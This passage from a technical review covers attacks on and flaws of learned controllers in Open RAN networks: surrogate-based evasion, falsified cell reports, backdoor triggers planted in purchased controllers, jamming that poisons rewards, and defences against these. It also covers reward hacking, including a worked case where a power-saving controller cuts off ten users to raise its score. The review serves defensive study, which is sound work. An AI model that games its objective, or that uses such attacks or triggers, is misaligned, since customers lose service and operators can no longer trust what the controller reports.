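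Slower loops leave time to compute a separate change for each reading, but doing so for 500 readings from the power-saving rApp described below took almost 30 minutes. An attacker who wanted to mislead a controller of thousands of cells would therefore also find a universal change more practical. The effects of false data last longer in a slow loop, because a wrong decision by an rApp may stand for minutes or hours, while an xApp reads fresh figures within a second.

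### Misleading an xApp without seeing inside it

Attackers are unlikely to have full knowledge of the victim's model, because vendors rarely publish their models. Gajjar and colleagues built a similar jamming detector on a laboratory network with real radio transmissions, and let the attacker see only its inputs and answers. The attacker used 3,000 spectrograms and the detector's answers to train a copy, called a surrogate, and then worked out changes to the inputs that fooled the copy. These changes often fooled the original too, because two models trained on the same data for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries.

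They tried five surrogates. Base has the same architecture as the victim, which is the best case for the attacker. DenseNet, MobileNet and ResNet are standard image-recognition networks, and the fifth is a minimal single-layer network. The table gives the victim's accuracy after the attack, with the average change actually made to the data in brackets.

| Surrogate | Separate change per input, limit 0.2 | Universal change, limit 0.2 | Universal change, limit 0.5 |
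|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8% (0.188) | 72.9% (0.060) | 35.8% (0.151) |
| DenseNet | 66.2% (0.194) | 89.2% (0.064) | 37.3% (0.159) |
| MobileNet | 63.6% (0.194) | 92.7% (0.063) | 59.8% (0.159) |
| ResNet | 50.3% (0.194) | 93.3% (0.067) | 76.4% (0.168) |
| Single layer | 81.0% (0.194) | 97.4% (0.049) | 72.0% (0.122) |

At the same limit of 0.2, one attack leaves the xApp with 5.8 per cent accuracy and another with 89.2 per cent. These results are not directly comparable because the first attack uses the Base surrogate and a separate change for each input, while the second uses DenseNet and the same change for all inputs. The first attack also changed the data about three times as much on average.

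With a separate change for each input, replacing the Base surrogate with DenseNet raises the victim's accuracy from 5.8 to 66.2 per cent, so much of the attack's power came from knowing the victim's architecture. With the Base surrogate, using one universal change instead raises accuracy from 5.8 to 72.9 per cent, though part of that increase is because the universal change is smaller on average.

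Gajjar and colleagues argue that universal changes lower accuracy more than separate changes for each input when the average change is similar, and they compare universal changes at a limit of 0.5 with separate ones at 0.2. The average over the four surrogates other than Base narrowly supports this, with accuracy falling to 61 per cent under universal changes and 65 per cent under separate ones. However, separate changes work better with ResNet, and much better with Base. Speed is therefore the strongest reason for an attacker to prefer a universal change.

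They also compared four ways of computing the change. DeepFool, the most precise, worked best for separate changes. The simplest, which takes a single step in the direction that most increases the model's error, worked best for universal changes. The surrogate method needed a limit only 0.09 higher than an attacker with full knowledge needed for a comparable effect.

In the live test, the universal change made the xApp miss the jammer, so the base station stayed on a fixed setting, errors rose and throughput fell. Changes made separately for each input did less damage, because the attacker often finished them too late and the xApp sometimes still detected the jammer.

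The spectrogram results may not carry over to commercial networks. Chiejina and colleagues explain that the usual Open RAN split of a base station leaves the early signal processing in the radio unit, so raw signal samples don't reach the RIC. An xApp would mostly have KPIs, so the KPI version of the detector is the more realistic target. The surrogate attack worked on that version too.

### Switching off cells at the busy hour

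For the non-real-time RIC, Gajjar and colleagues tested an attack on a power-saving rApp. The rApp reads the share of resource blocks in use in a coverage cell, its two capacity cells and neighbouring cells, then switches the first capacity cell, the second or both on or off. The researchers trained it on 40 days of load data from a real city's network. The attacker used a single change that works across different inputs and steers the rApp towards a chosen action, because switching off both capacity cells in a busy period does more harm than a random error.

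With input changes limited to 0.5, the attack produced the chosen wrong action in 79 per cent of attempts with the Base surrogate, 69 per cent with MobileNet and 32 per cent with DenseNet. It produced some wrong action in 95, 90 and 64 per cent of attempts, respectively. With a limit of 0.2, it produced the chosen action in 41 per cent of attempts with Base, 11 per cent with MobileNet and none with DenseNet. All three surrogates matched the rApp's normal answers more than 99 per cent of the time, so a close match did not guarantee an effective attack. If the inputs are scaled from 0 to 1, as is common, a limit of 0.5 allows large changes, up to half the full range.

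The researchers then ran the attack in an emulator with three coverage cells and six capacity cells. The attack caused two capacity cells to be switched off at peak time. Users of those cells moved to the coverage cell underneath, which was already serving its own users, and throughput dropped suddenly.

In this rApp, the model decides both when a cell sleeps and when it wakes. A written rule for waking cells, like Entel Peru's, would have limited the damage if it took the load directly from the base station rather than from the figures the attacker had altered.

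### Attackers who only report false figures

Operators increasingly share networks. For example, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica give each other access to thousands of sites in Germany, and Vodafone and Orange share sites in parts of Spain. If one controller manages several companies' cells, each company supplies part of the data and has an interest in the result. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) studies a partner that wants more users on its own cell because its pay depends on how many it serves.

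The traffic-steering system has several xApps. One stores the KPIs that cells report, another picks out phones with unusually poor service, and a third predicts the quality each phone would get from neighbouring cells. A fourth moves the phone if a neighbour looks better. Without write access to anyone else's data, the attacking cell slightly falsified its own KPIs so that the prediction for it came out too high. In a simulated radio network connected to the reference RIC, it received 248.5 per cent more users than it should have, about three and a half times as many.

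Radio signals from outside can have a similar effect. Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, targeted a reinforcement-learning controller that assigns radio capacity to users. Fake phones or jammers send signals that mislead the controller about radio conditions and demand. In their evaluation, users' data rates fell by up to 40 per cent and packet delivery by up to 77.74 per cent, with the worst effects on services that need very short delays. However, the attack uses the trained controller to work out the false signals. Someone with only a transmitter would first have to obtain or imitate the controller, and then produce the intended readings through a changing radio channel.

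*Adversarial machine learning threat analysis and remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2025) lists the possible attackers, their capabilities and their goals, demonstrates an attack on a traffic-steering model, and provides a tool that rates the risk for a given use case.

### Defences against evasion

Gajjar and colleagues tested two defences. In adversarial training, engineers add altered inputs, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data so that the model learns to ignore such changes. In defensive distillation, they train a second model on the first one's probabilities (say, 70 per cent interference and 30 per cent none) rather than only on yes-or-no labels. This smooths the model's response, which leaves an attacker with smaller gradients to use when altering inputs.

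Neither defence stopped the attack on the spectrogram xApp. Distillation forced the attacker to raise the average change by only 0.05. Adversarial training forced an increase of 0.16, but the attack still succeeded once the average change reached 0.35. Gajjar and colleagues suggest that distillation did little because the attacker uses the surrogate's gradients and doesn't need the victim's. The test of adversarial training favoured the defender, because the altered training examples came from the same type of surrogate that the attacker used.

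Chiejina and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. In their tests, distillation beat adversarial training, restoring accuracy to 96 per cent for spectrograms and 98.3 per cent for KPIs. The rankings probably differ because of the training data. Chiejina and colleagues prepared their adversarially trained model with changes of size 0.02, then attacked it with changes of up to 0.1, while Gajjar and colleagues trained with seven sizes from 0.02 to 0.5. This fits Kirana and colleagues' warning that a model trained on known attacks can become weaker against new ones. They add that the extra computing may be too much for equipment in the radio network.

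A third approach leaves the model unchanged and checks its inputs. Kakani, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating ML-Driven Adversarial Attacks on xApps Using Dynamic Defense Mechanisms*, attacked a detection xApp on a testbed and cut its accuracy from 92 per cent to 16 per cent with one method and about 10 per cent with another. A separate defence xApp that looks for anomalies in the sequence of measurements restored accuracy to as much as 84 and 93 per cent respectively.

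Aizikovich and colleagues trained a detector on honest reports only. It learns to compress and rebuild each cell's figures in the context of the whole network, and flags reports that it rebuilds badly. It was right 99.2 per cent of the time, but false alarms could still be a problem in a large network. If 10,000 cells each report every 15 minutes, they send 960,000 reports a day, and a false-alarm rate of 0.8 per cent would produce about 7,700 false alarms.

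### Hidden triggers from the training stage

Poisoning corrupts the data or feedback from which a model learns. Buying trained models exposes operators to this risk. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, point out that training a good reinforcement-learning controller takes more computing power than many operators can afford, so a market in trained controllers is growing. A dishonest vendor can train a controller to perform well on ordinary data but choose a harmful action when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the KPIs. An acceptance test will not reveal this unless the test data include the trigger.

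Uddin and colleagues propose a filter that works without access to the inside of the model. Their controller reads eight indicators over 20 time steps, 160 numbers in all. These numbers aren't independent. When reception worsens, download speed and signal quality fall together and errors rise. Normal readings therefore vary along only a few combinations of the 160. The operator first runs the app in a clean test cell to learn those combinations. In live use, the filter removes everything that does not fit them before the controller sees the data. Its success depends on how much of the trigger $d$ lies outside normal variation:

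$$\eta = \frac{\|d_{\text{outside}}\|}{\|d\|}$$

When $\eta$ is 1, the filter deletes the whole trigger. In tests with real network measurements and four ways of planting the trigger, this fully restored the controller's performance. The filter restores less performance as $\eta$ falls. A trigger that resembles ordinary poor reception passes through the filter, and the filter's alarm detects it no better than chance. A more flexible classifier could still distinguish such a trigger from poor reception, so detection may be possible where this filter fails.

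These experiments used a simplified controller that can only maintain or degrade service, so they show whether a trigger works but not how much harm it would do in a real network. The attacker must also be able to influence the training and later place the trigger in the live measurements.

### Jamming as false feedback

Some reinforcement-learning controllers continue to learn after deployment, which gives an attacker another target, the reward. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, simulated one cell with three slices: ordinary broadband, a highly reliable service with short delays, and a service for large numbers of small devices such as meters. The cell has 11 resource blocks, and a request from the three slices needs 5, 3 and 1 of them respectively. At each step the controller chooses which slices to serve and receives the reward

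$$r = \sum_{k} w_k s_k - 2 \sum_{k} (1 - \text{SLA}_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if slice $k$ had a request and the cell served it successfully, and the weights $w_k$ are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. $\text{SLA}_k$ is 1 if the slice is meeting its service-level agreement, measured over the last 20 steps. This agreement is the operator's promise to the customer on speed and on the share of requests served.

The attacker can't change the controller's data, but it can jam up to 5 blocks' worth of transmissions. If the cell serves all three slices successfully and meets all three agreements, the reward is 1.3. If jamming blocks the second and third slices for long enough to breach their agreements, the reward for the same decision is $0.6 - 4 = -3.4$. The failures are real, but the controller can't attribute them to a jammer, so it learns that a good allocation was bad.

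Under attack, the reliable slice and the device slice breached their agreements much more often, at almost equal rates, while broadband was barely affected. The attacker had learned to avoid broadband because jamming it would use the whole budget of 5 blocks, whereas jamming the other two slices together takes only 4.

After the jamming stopped, the controller's reward returned to the level of one that had never been attacked. The broadband slice recovered first. The other two took longer, partly because of how the simulation measures breaches. The reliable slice has a request in about 40 per cent of steps, or roughly 8 in each 20-step window. Its target is 95 per cent, so one failure in 8 can put it in breach until that failure drops out of the window.

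It is less clear how much of the harm came from misleading the controller. The three slices need a total of 9 blocks and the cell has 11, so the best policy is to serve every request. A fixed rule that did so would have lost the same transmissions to jamming. Tashman and Cherkaoui compare their controller with an undisturbed copy and with an earlier learned design, but not with such a rule. A cell with too few blocks for all three slices would be a better test, because a misled controller could then give capacity to the wrong slice.

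### Would cruder damage be easier?

Much of this research assumes a malicious app that can write to the shared data layer, but an attacker with that access may not need to fool a model to disrupt the network. On the platform that Salim and Lin tested, any xApp could cut the RIC off from its base stations. An app with permission to send control commands could switch cells off directly.

Villa and colleagues compared the threats listed in the O-RAN ALLIANCE's specifications with published experiments. They found about 25 studies of the near-real-time RIC, which has 77 listed threats, one study of the distributed unit, which has 47, and none of the operator's management system, which has 48. One reason is that the RIC's software is free to download, while realistic management systems are hard to reproduce in a university. They advise researchers to move on from "redundant ML adversarial examples"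 to the network's "plumbing".

The experiments only partly support the usual reply that a crash sets off alarms while small changes go unnoticed. Universal changes limited to 0.05 left the jamming detector at least 94.8 per cent accurate, and the changes that did serious damage were up to ten times larger. Chiejina and colleagues found that people could see the changes to a spectrogram at a limit of just 0.03, although in practice nobody looks at the images an xApp reads. Software checks caught much of the manipulation in the tests above. Customers would also notice the effects, since throughput fell sharply in the emulator. A daily check like Entel Peru's could detect such a drop, but it would not identify false data as the cause.

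Crashing the near-real-time RIC does different damage from feeding it false data. A crash mainly reduces network performance, because base stations are required to keep working without the RIC, and Salim and Lin expect that phones may stay connected. False data leaves the RIC running, so harmful commands continue to reach the base stations. The operator's logs would also show the commands coming from a legitimate app, so engineers would probably look for a bug in that app first.

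The objection is also weak when attackers have no write access. The partner in *Rogue Cell* wants more paying users and would gain nothing by crashing the RIC. A vendor can plant a trigger in a model without any permissions on the operator's platform. The objection partly applies to jammers, because they can disrupt a cell whether or not a learned controller runs it.

An operator with limited time should probably restrict write permissions and repair the platform's ordinary flaws first, because this blocks both the crude attacks and evasion through the shared data layer. These measures would not stop a partner's cell from reporting false figures or remove a trigger from a purchased model. To deal with those threats, the operator has to compare reports from different sources and run its own tests of the model's behaviour.

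## Controllers that optimise the wrong quantity

A learned controller can harm customers even when its data are accurate and nobody is attacking it. Engineers have to express the operator's goals as a reward that the controller learns to maximise. Operators want fast service, few dropped calls, low electricity bills and coverage for everyone, and these goals partly conflict. If the reward omits or underweights one of them, the controller may score well at that goal's expense. Researchers call scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose specification gaming or reward hacking.

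### Turning goals into a weighted sum

Engineers usually pick one indicator for each goal, multiply each indicator by a weight and add the results. Tsampazi, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based xApps in O-RAN*, did this for a cell with 50 resource blocks and three slices, for broadband, low-delay traffic and small devices such as sensors. Their controllers maximise

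$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_{j} w_j\, r_{j,t}$$

Here $r_{j,t}$ is the average indicator for the users of slice $j$ at step $t$, $w_j$ is its weight, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards as in Q-learning. The indicator is throughput for broadband and the number of packets sent for sensors. For the third slice it should be delay, but a base station can't measure end-to-end delay, so the researchers used the number of bytes waiting in the base station's buffer, with a negative weight. If a packet is held up before it reaches the base station, the customer gets it late, but the delay doesn't add to that buffer.

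Because the indicators have different units, the weights also have to convert between them. Tsampazi and colleagues set each weight by dividing a priority factor by the indicator's highest recorded value. For broadband this gave 1,000 / 13.88 Mbit/s, or about 72 points per Mbit/s. In their default setting, each sensor packet adds 0.229 points and each byte in the low-delay buffer subtracts 0.00005.

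It takes some arithmetic to see how strongly the scoring favours broadband. The largest number of sensor packets on record, 304, adds about 70 points, slightly less than one extra Mbit/s of broadband. Filling the low-delay buffer to its recorded maximum of 20,186 bytes subtracts about 1 point, which an extra 14 kbit/s of broadband would offset. An operator who asked for a controller that "balances" three services would probably not expect this weighting.

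The same research group later built a tool, described in *PandORA* (2024), that generates such controllers from a short file. The operator lists the slices, indicators and weights, and the software assembles the training data and trains the controller. One example file applies weights of 0.5, 0.25 and −1 to three different quantities: a mixture of bit rate and packets, a packet count, and a buffer size. Unless the software first rescales these quantities, the weights of 0.5 and 0.25 do not make broadband count twice as much as sensors.

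### The same cell under different rewards

Tsampazi and colleagues trained 12 controllers and ran them on Colosseum, an emulator that connects real radio hardware through simulated radio conditions. Some controllers set only the split of blocks between slices, some set only the scheduling method (how a slice shares its blocks among its own users), and some set both. The table gives the median results for four of the controllers. Under the alternative weights, a sensor packet is worth 1.5 points instead of 0.229.

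| What the controller sets | $\gamma$ | Weights | Broadband (Mbit/s) | Sensor packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split and scheduling | 0.5 | Default | 4.168 | 16 |
| Split only | 0.5 | Default | 4.114 | 26 |
| Split only | 0.99 | Default | 3.636 | 37 |
| Split and scheduling | 0.5 | Alternative | 4.208 | 21 |

Under the default weights, the best controller for broadband was the worst for sensors. It delivered 1.3 per cent more broadband throughput than the controller in the second row, but 38 per cent fewer sensor packets. If the medians are used in place of averages, its default reward is still higher, because the extra throughput adds 3.9 points and the missing packets subtract only 2.3.

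Raising the sensor weight helped sensors, as expected, but broadband throughput also rose by 1 per cent. The controller in the last row scores higher on the default reward (about 308 points) than the one in the first row (304), which was trained on that reward. The first controller had therefore not found the best behaviour for its own objective. The 1 per cent difference may be noise, but a weight is clearly less predictable than a dial that moves capacity from one slice to another, because changing it also changes which behaviours the controller comes across during training.

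The low-delay slice's median buffer was empty in every configuration, although keeping it empty barely raised the reward. The slice's traffic was light, and every split that *PandORA* permits gives it at least 5 of the 50 blocks. This minimum probably protected the slice more than the reward did. In a test with moving phones at a location missing from the training data, one controller left a median of 52 bytes waiting. That lowered its reward by less than 0.003 points, so the reward gave almost no incentive to do better.

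*Intent-based Radio Scheduler for RAN Slicing* (Nahum, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) describes another weakness of rewards that only track whether a quantity goes up or down. If the objective is to maximise broadband throughput, nobody can check whether the controller has met it, because no minimum was stated. Fixed weights also need retuning for each mix of slices and users. Rewards that only record whether a requirement was met give a near miss and a severe shortfall the same score. Nahum and colleagues instead reward the controller for reducing the distance to each slice's stated requirement and train it to serve high-priority slices first. In their simulations, this protected high-priority slices 40 per cent better than the methods they compared it with.

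### When a reward can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be how well a controller $\pi$ serves the real goal over time, and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ the total reward it expects to collect. The proxy is hackable if there are two controllers $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

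In other words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the reward and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms of equal importance. A reward that covers only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but safe, because no change that raises the reward makes the house dirtier overall. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although cleaning two rooms is better. Omitting details is safe in this example only if the omitted details together matter no more than any one of those included.

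Skalse and colleagues proved that if a controller may behave in any way, including at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true goal does or gives them all the same score. The proof is easiest when the proxy and the true goal agree on the best and the worst controller. A mixed controller tosses a weighted coin once at the start, then follows the best controller with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. On each measure, any other controller scores the same as some mixture. Suppose a controller matches $\lambda = 0.6$ on the true goal and $\lambda = 0.8$ on the proxy. The mixture with $\lambda = 0.7$ then does better than this controller on the true goal but worse on the proxy, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy avoids this only if the two values of $\lambda$ are equal for every controller, in which case the proxy and the true goal rank all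 controllers identically.

The result is more encouraging for a finite list of behaviours, where a safe and useful proxy always exists. An operator who lets software choose among four approved night-time schedules for a cell can compare all four and look for reversals, which isn't possible when the software sets every offset and power level freely.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward may never be hacked, because training may not reach the harmful behaviour. But they describe earlier experiments in which real performance rose with the reward for a while, then collapsed as the reward kept rising. A controller that does well in a short pilot could therefore still go wrong if it continues to learn.

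### An example with one small cell

In this invented example, a network has 200 users. Of these, 190 get 20 Mbit/s each. The other 10 can connect only through one small cell and get 4 Mbit/s each. The reward is the mean throughput per connected user, in Mbit/s, minus 0.5 times the power consumption in kilowatts. The network uses 5 kW with the small cell on and 4.2 kW with it off.

| | Cell on | Cell off, lost users ignored | Cell off, lost users counted as zero |
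|---|---|---|---|
| Mean throughput | 19.2 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Power term | −2.5 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Reward | 16.7 | 17.9 | 16.9 |

With the cell off, the 10 users have no service and are no longer counted as connected. They were the slowest users, so the average rises. The controller's reward increases both because it saved power and because it cut off those customers.

The obvious fix, counting the lost users' throughput as zero, lowers the reward for switching off to 16.9, which is still above the 16.7 for leaving the cell on. The 10 users contributed only 40 Mbit/s in total, which adds 0.2 to the average over 200 users, while the power saving adds 0.4 to the reward. At these weights, the controller would keep the cell on only if more than 20 such users depended on it.

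An extra penalty for each lost user helps, but how much it helps depends on the site. With a penalty of 0.03 per user, switching off a cell that 10 people depend on deducts 0.5 points, which outweighs the power saving, so the cell stays on. Where 7 people depend on it, the deduction is 0.35 points, which is less than the saving, and the cell goes off. A penalty large enough to protect a single person here could still be too small at a site with a bigger power saving. Only a hard coverage limit, which forbids switching off any cell that is some user's only connection, prevents the switch-off regardless of the penalty and the power saving. To apply the limit, the operator has to identify those users while the cell is still on.

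Entel Peru's example score had a similar gap, and the system relied on its separate safeguard to notice weak coverage.

### Rewards that undervalue the future

The discount factor $\gamma$ changes what the controller aims for. Operators usually care about average service over a long period, in which next week matters as much as today, but most reinforcement learning gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward 50 steps ahead has about 8 per cent of its value, and one 90 steps ahead has 1 per cent. A controller that acts once a second therefore takes almost no account of anything more than a minute and a half away.

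Yang, Yang and Shen (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Radio Resource Management*, measured the effect of the discount factor $\gamma$ in a simulated network with three slices. Their reward was throughput minus four times the share of packets that arrived more than 100 milliseconds late. Total reward over 200-step runs rose from 10.5 with $\gamma = 0.9$ to 15.7 with $\gamma = 0.99$. Setting $\gamma$ to 1, so that all steps count equally, worked at first and then made training unstable.

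They avoided this by removing $\gamma$ and comparing each reward with a running estimate $\rho$ of the average. Let $V(s)$ be the controller's estimate of how good state $s$ is. The standard method and the average-reward method correct this estimate by

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta = r - \rho + V(s') - V(s)$$

With the second formula, a step counts as good if it beats the long-run average, or leads to a state from which the controller can beat it. The new controller did 15 per cent better than the standard one with $\gamma = 0.99$. It needs one more setting, the speed at which $\rho$ changes, which requires careful tuning.

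In the emulator tests by Tsampazi and colleagues, the choice of $\gamma$ also determined which customers gained. For controllers that set only the block split, raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.99 increased sensor packets from 26 to 37 and cut broadband from 4.1 to 3.6 Mbit/s. Both controllers used the same weights, so an engineer reviewing the weights for fairness would have found no difference between the two.

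### Cases from video streaming and congestion control

The clearest example of gaming near the telecom field comes from video players, which download a film in short pieces and choose the picture quality of each. Pensieve, a well-known learned player, maximises a weighted score that rewards high quality and penalises pauses and changes in quality. In *Tiyuntsong*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2018) trained Pensieve for about seven days with its default settings. It ended up with a simple policy of fetching the lowest quality until the buffer was full enough to fetch the highest. The score stayed high, though viewers would have had to watch the worst picture first. This was not what the score's designers intended, although the policy could be defended as sensible on a poor connection, and the researchers were presenting a rival method.

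*Self-play Reinforcement Learning for Video Transmission* (Huang, Zhang and Sun, 2020), a follow-up from the same laboratory, compared the strategy that maximises a weighted score with the one that best meets the actual requirement, which was to avoid pauses first and then raise quality. The two strategies differed on both a constant 0.5 Mbit/s connection and a recorded real one. The researchers concluded that no fixed set of weights suits every network condition, and replaced the score with an ordered rule. Their software plays the same video several times from the same starting point, compares the attempts in pairs under that rule, and trains the model towards the winners. A similar rule for the small cell would put coverage first and power second, so no power saving could make up for 10 lost users.

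Weighted rewards can also work in a live service if engineers put effort into designing them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (*Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) ran a learned player on Facebook's video platform for a week, over more than 30 million viewing sessions. It outperformed the existing hand-designed algorithms. They used an automated search to shape the reward because the goals for viewing quality conflicted.

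Congestion control software decides how fast a computer sends data, so that links stay busy without long queues. *CCLab* (2026) trains an adversary to make congestion controllers perform badly. In the simplest design, the adversary's reward was the negative of the reward used to train learned controllers. Against BBR and Vegas, two hand-written controllers, this adversary greatly reduced link use but also shortened the queues. Sending less data always shortens queues, so this was a weak demonstration of failure. The researchers changed the reward so that the adversary could no longer succeed just by reducing congestion. Engineers who test network controllers with learned adversaries therefore have to design the adversary's reward carefully, as well as any reward used to train the controller.

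### Setting a limit on cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps some goals out of the weighted sum. The engineer defines a cost, such as delay or the number of users without coverage, and asks for

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \epsilon$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ the expected cost and $\epsilon$ the limit. A common way to solve this is to maximise

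$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - \epsilon\big)$$

and to adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ during training. It rises while the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below.

In the small-cell example, with lost users counted as zero, switching the cell off gains 0.2 points and leaves 10 people without coverage. Once the penalty $\lambda$ passes 0.02 per person, the controller does better with the cell on. The engineer doesn't have to guess the penalty, because it is learned in training. However, $\lambda$ rises only while the controller is breaking the limit, so this training should take place in a simulator.

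The limit applies to an average, so the controller can meet it and still cause serious failures. If the limit is an average of one uncovered user, the controller may switch the cell off for a tenth of the time, leaving 10 people without service for 2.4 hours a day. A limit of zero would prevent this, since the number of uncovered users can't be negative. But delay is never zero, so any workable limit on average delay allows some very late packets.

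### SafeSlice

Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025), in *SafeSlice*, tried to close this gap for network slices with two limits, one on average delay over a long period and the other on every tenth-of-a-second decision window.

The long-run limit is part of the reward. Half of the reward is for using few resource blocks, and half is for low delay, with a term that drops steeply as a slice approaches its limit. A safety layer enforces the limit for each window. Before a decision takes effect, a separate model predicts the delay in each slice. If a prediction exceeds the limit, the safety layer replaces the proposed split of blocks with the nearest split predicted to be safe, which preserves most of the efficiency of the original decision.

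They tested this in a simulator with voice, video and virtual-reality gaming, using recorded traffic from real games. The limit for gaming was 10 milliseconds, and in some tests they tightened it to 5 after training. They compared three types of controller:

- A controller with the same reward but no safety layer broke the long-run limit in all four types of test, including the one that matched its training conditions.
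- A controller with a multiplier $\lambda$ kept violations low only when traffic and limits resembled those in training.
- SafeSlice kept to the long-run limit and had far fewer violations in single windows, including under new traffic and tighter limits.

Compared with any of the alternatives, SafeSlice's largest reductions were 83 per cent in average delay, 93 per cent in violations in single windows and 22 per cent in the use of resource blocks. The reduction in blocks must be relative to the controller with the multiplier, because the one without a safety layer used the fewest blocks. The controller without a safety layer did so by letting delay grow, which the delay term was meant to prevent. Nagib and colleagues conclude that putting limits only into the reward is not enough.

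SafeSlice can still leave individual customers with excessive delays, because its delay figure is an average over a slice's users. Suppose three players have delays of 4, 4 and 19 milliseconds. The average is 9, so the slice meets its limit of 10, although one player has nearly twice the permitted delay. A limit on the longest delay would be stricter, but one user's delay is harder to predict than the average of several.

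The predictions also had a typical error of 4.4 milliseconds, which is tolerable for a 10-millisecond limit but almost as large as a 5-millisecond one. SafeSlice did worse when the limit was tighter, and the researchers suggest that prediction error was one cause. Their published procedure has no step for an overloaded cell in which no split is predicted to be safe. Someone must then receive poor service, so the operator needs an order of priority. Nahum's method has one, but Nagib's does not. The safety layer is also a learned model, so it does not replace fixed limits enforced outside the model, which a later section covers.

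### Evidence from live networks

There appears to be no public record of a learned controller exploiting a flaw in its reward in a live mobile network. The results on slicing come from simulators and an emulator, and Pensieve's odd policy comes from an experiment with a trained model. Entel Peru's log of withheld changes is the closest to such a record, but a badly chosen threshold would explain the worse service in those cells equally well.

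The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence of safety. Few controllers trained by reward run in live networks, and most of those adjust a single threshold within narrow bounds. Operators also have little reason to publish such failures and might not notice them. In the small-cell example, average speed rises and power consumption falls, so the controller looks successful on the dashboard until the 10 customers complain.

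This pattern is common outside telecoms. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, most of them reported for the first time by the researchers involved. It distinguishes systems that exploit a flawed objective from systems that do something their developers thought the environment prevented. Both could happen in a network. An operator might leave coverage out of the reward, or might wrongly assume that some other function would prevent the last cell in an area from being switched off. Language-model agents can also game their tasks, as a later section discusses.

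### Is this just bad tuning?

Many network engineers would say that this is the familiar problem of poorly chosen weights, and that the fix is to choose better ones. A written rule that switches a cell off below 15 per cent load would also cut off the 10 users, and nobody would call that hacking. Much of the evidence fits this view. For example, the controller that starved the sensor slice was following its weights, which gave sensors very little importance.

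The formal definition covers nearly every incomplete reward, so it doesn't settle whether these cases are hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that it counts too few rewards as safe, and that a definition of hacking needs a threshold for real performance. A natural threshold is the network's performance before the controller was deployed. By that standard, the small cell is a case of hacking, since the reward looked reasonable and the result was worse for customers than leaving the cell on. The sensor slice is harder to classify, because the researchers did not report how a simple fixed split would have performed.

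Bad tuning is a fair description of the cause, but retuning may not fix the problem. A written rule makes the same mistake everywhere, and an engineer can find the mistake by reading the rule. A learned controller searches for whatever raises the reward, so it may switch off only those cells where few people would lose service, which is where complaints are least likely to reach anyone. Better training makes this search more thorough, and new weights move the problem to other cells, as the penalty of 0.03 did when it protected 10 people but left 7 without service.

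An operator can test whether poor tuning caused a harm by correcting the relevant weight in the controller's objective, retraining the controller, and looking for the same harm in cells that played no part in the correction. If the harm is gone there too, the problem was tuning. If it reappears in another form, the operator should restrict what the controller may do, for example by removing some cells from its control.

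## Controllers that work against each other

A controller with accurate data and a sensible reward can still do harm when another controller is changing the same part of the network. A control conflict arises when two or more control apps make changes that undo or damage each other's results. This can happen even when no app is faulty, so testing each one alone may not reveal the problem.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

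The O-RAN ALLIANCE sorts conflicts into three kinds. In a direct conflict, two apps set the same control parameter to different values. One may raise a cell's transmit power to reach phones at its edge while the other lowers it to save electricity. The cell can use only one value, so the later command replaces the earlier one. Wadud and colleagues, who surveyed 106 papers from 2012 to November 2026, point out that the app whose command was replaced receives no notice. Its performance indicator doesn't improve, so it sends the command again in the next cycle.

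In an indirect conflict, apps change different parameters that affect the same indicator. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025) gives the example of one app that adjusts handover offsets to balance load and another that adjusts antenna tilt to raise capacity. Both changes move the boundary where phones switch cells.

In an implicit conflict, the apps share neither a parameter nor a target, but one worsens the other's performance indicator as a side effect. For example, an energy-saving app switches off part of a cell's capacity, and a service-quality app then records a drop in throughput with no information about the cause.

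Whether a conflict is indirect or implicit depends on what the operator knows. Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, call a conflict indirect if the link between the settings and the indicators can be observed, and implicit if it can't. Once engineers have recorded the link, an implicit conflict becomes indirect. By checking commands before they take effect, software can find direct conflicts and those indirect ones whose link has been recorded. An implicit conflict shows up only after an indicator has worsened.

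Conflicts also occur between control levels. An xApp may contradict a policy within a second of an rApp setting it, long before the rApp next checks its data. Apps on two RICs that control neighbouring areas can conflict too, and Wadud and colleagues found no O-RAN specification for resolving such conflicts.

### Two apps and one handover offset

The following example is invented, but researchers have studied this kind of conflict more than any other since 4G. Cell A is at 85 per cent load, and its neighbour B, which has the same capacity, is at 45 per cent. The handover margin is 3 dB in both directions.

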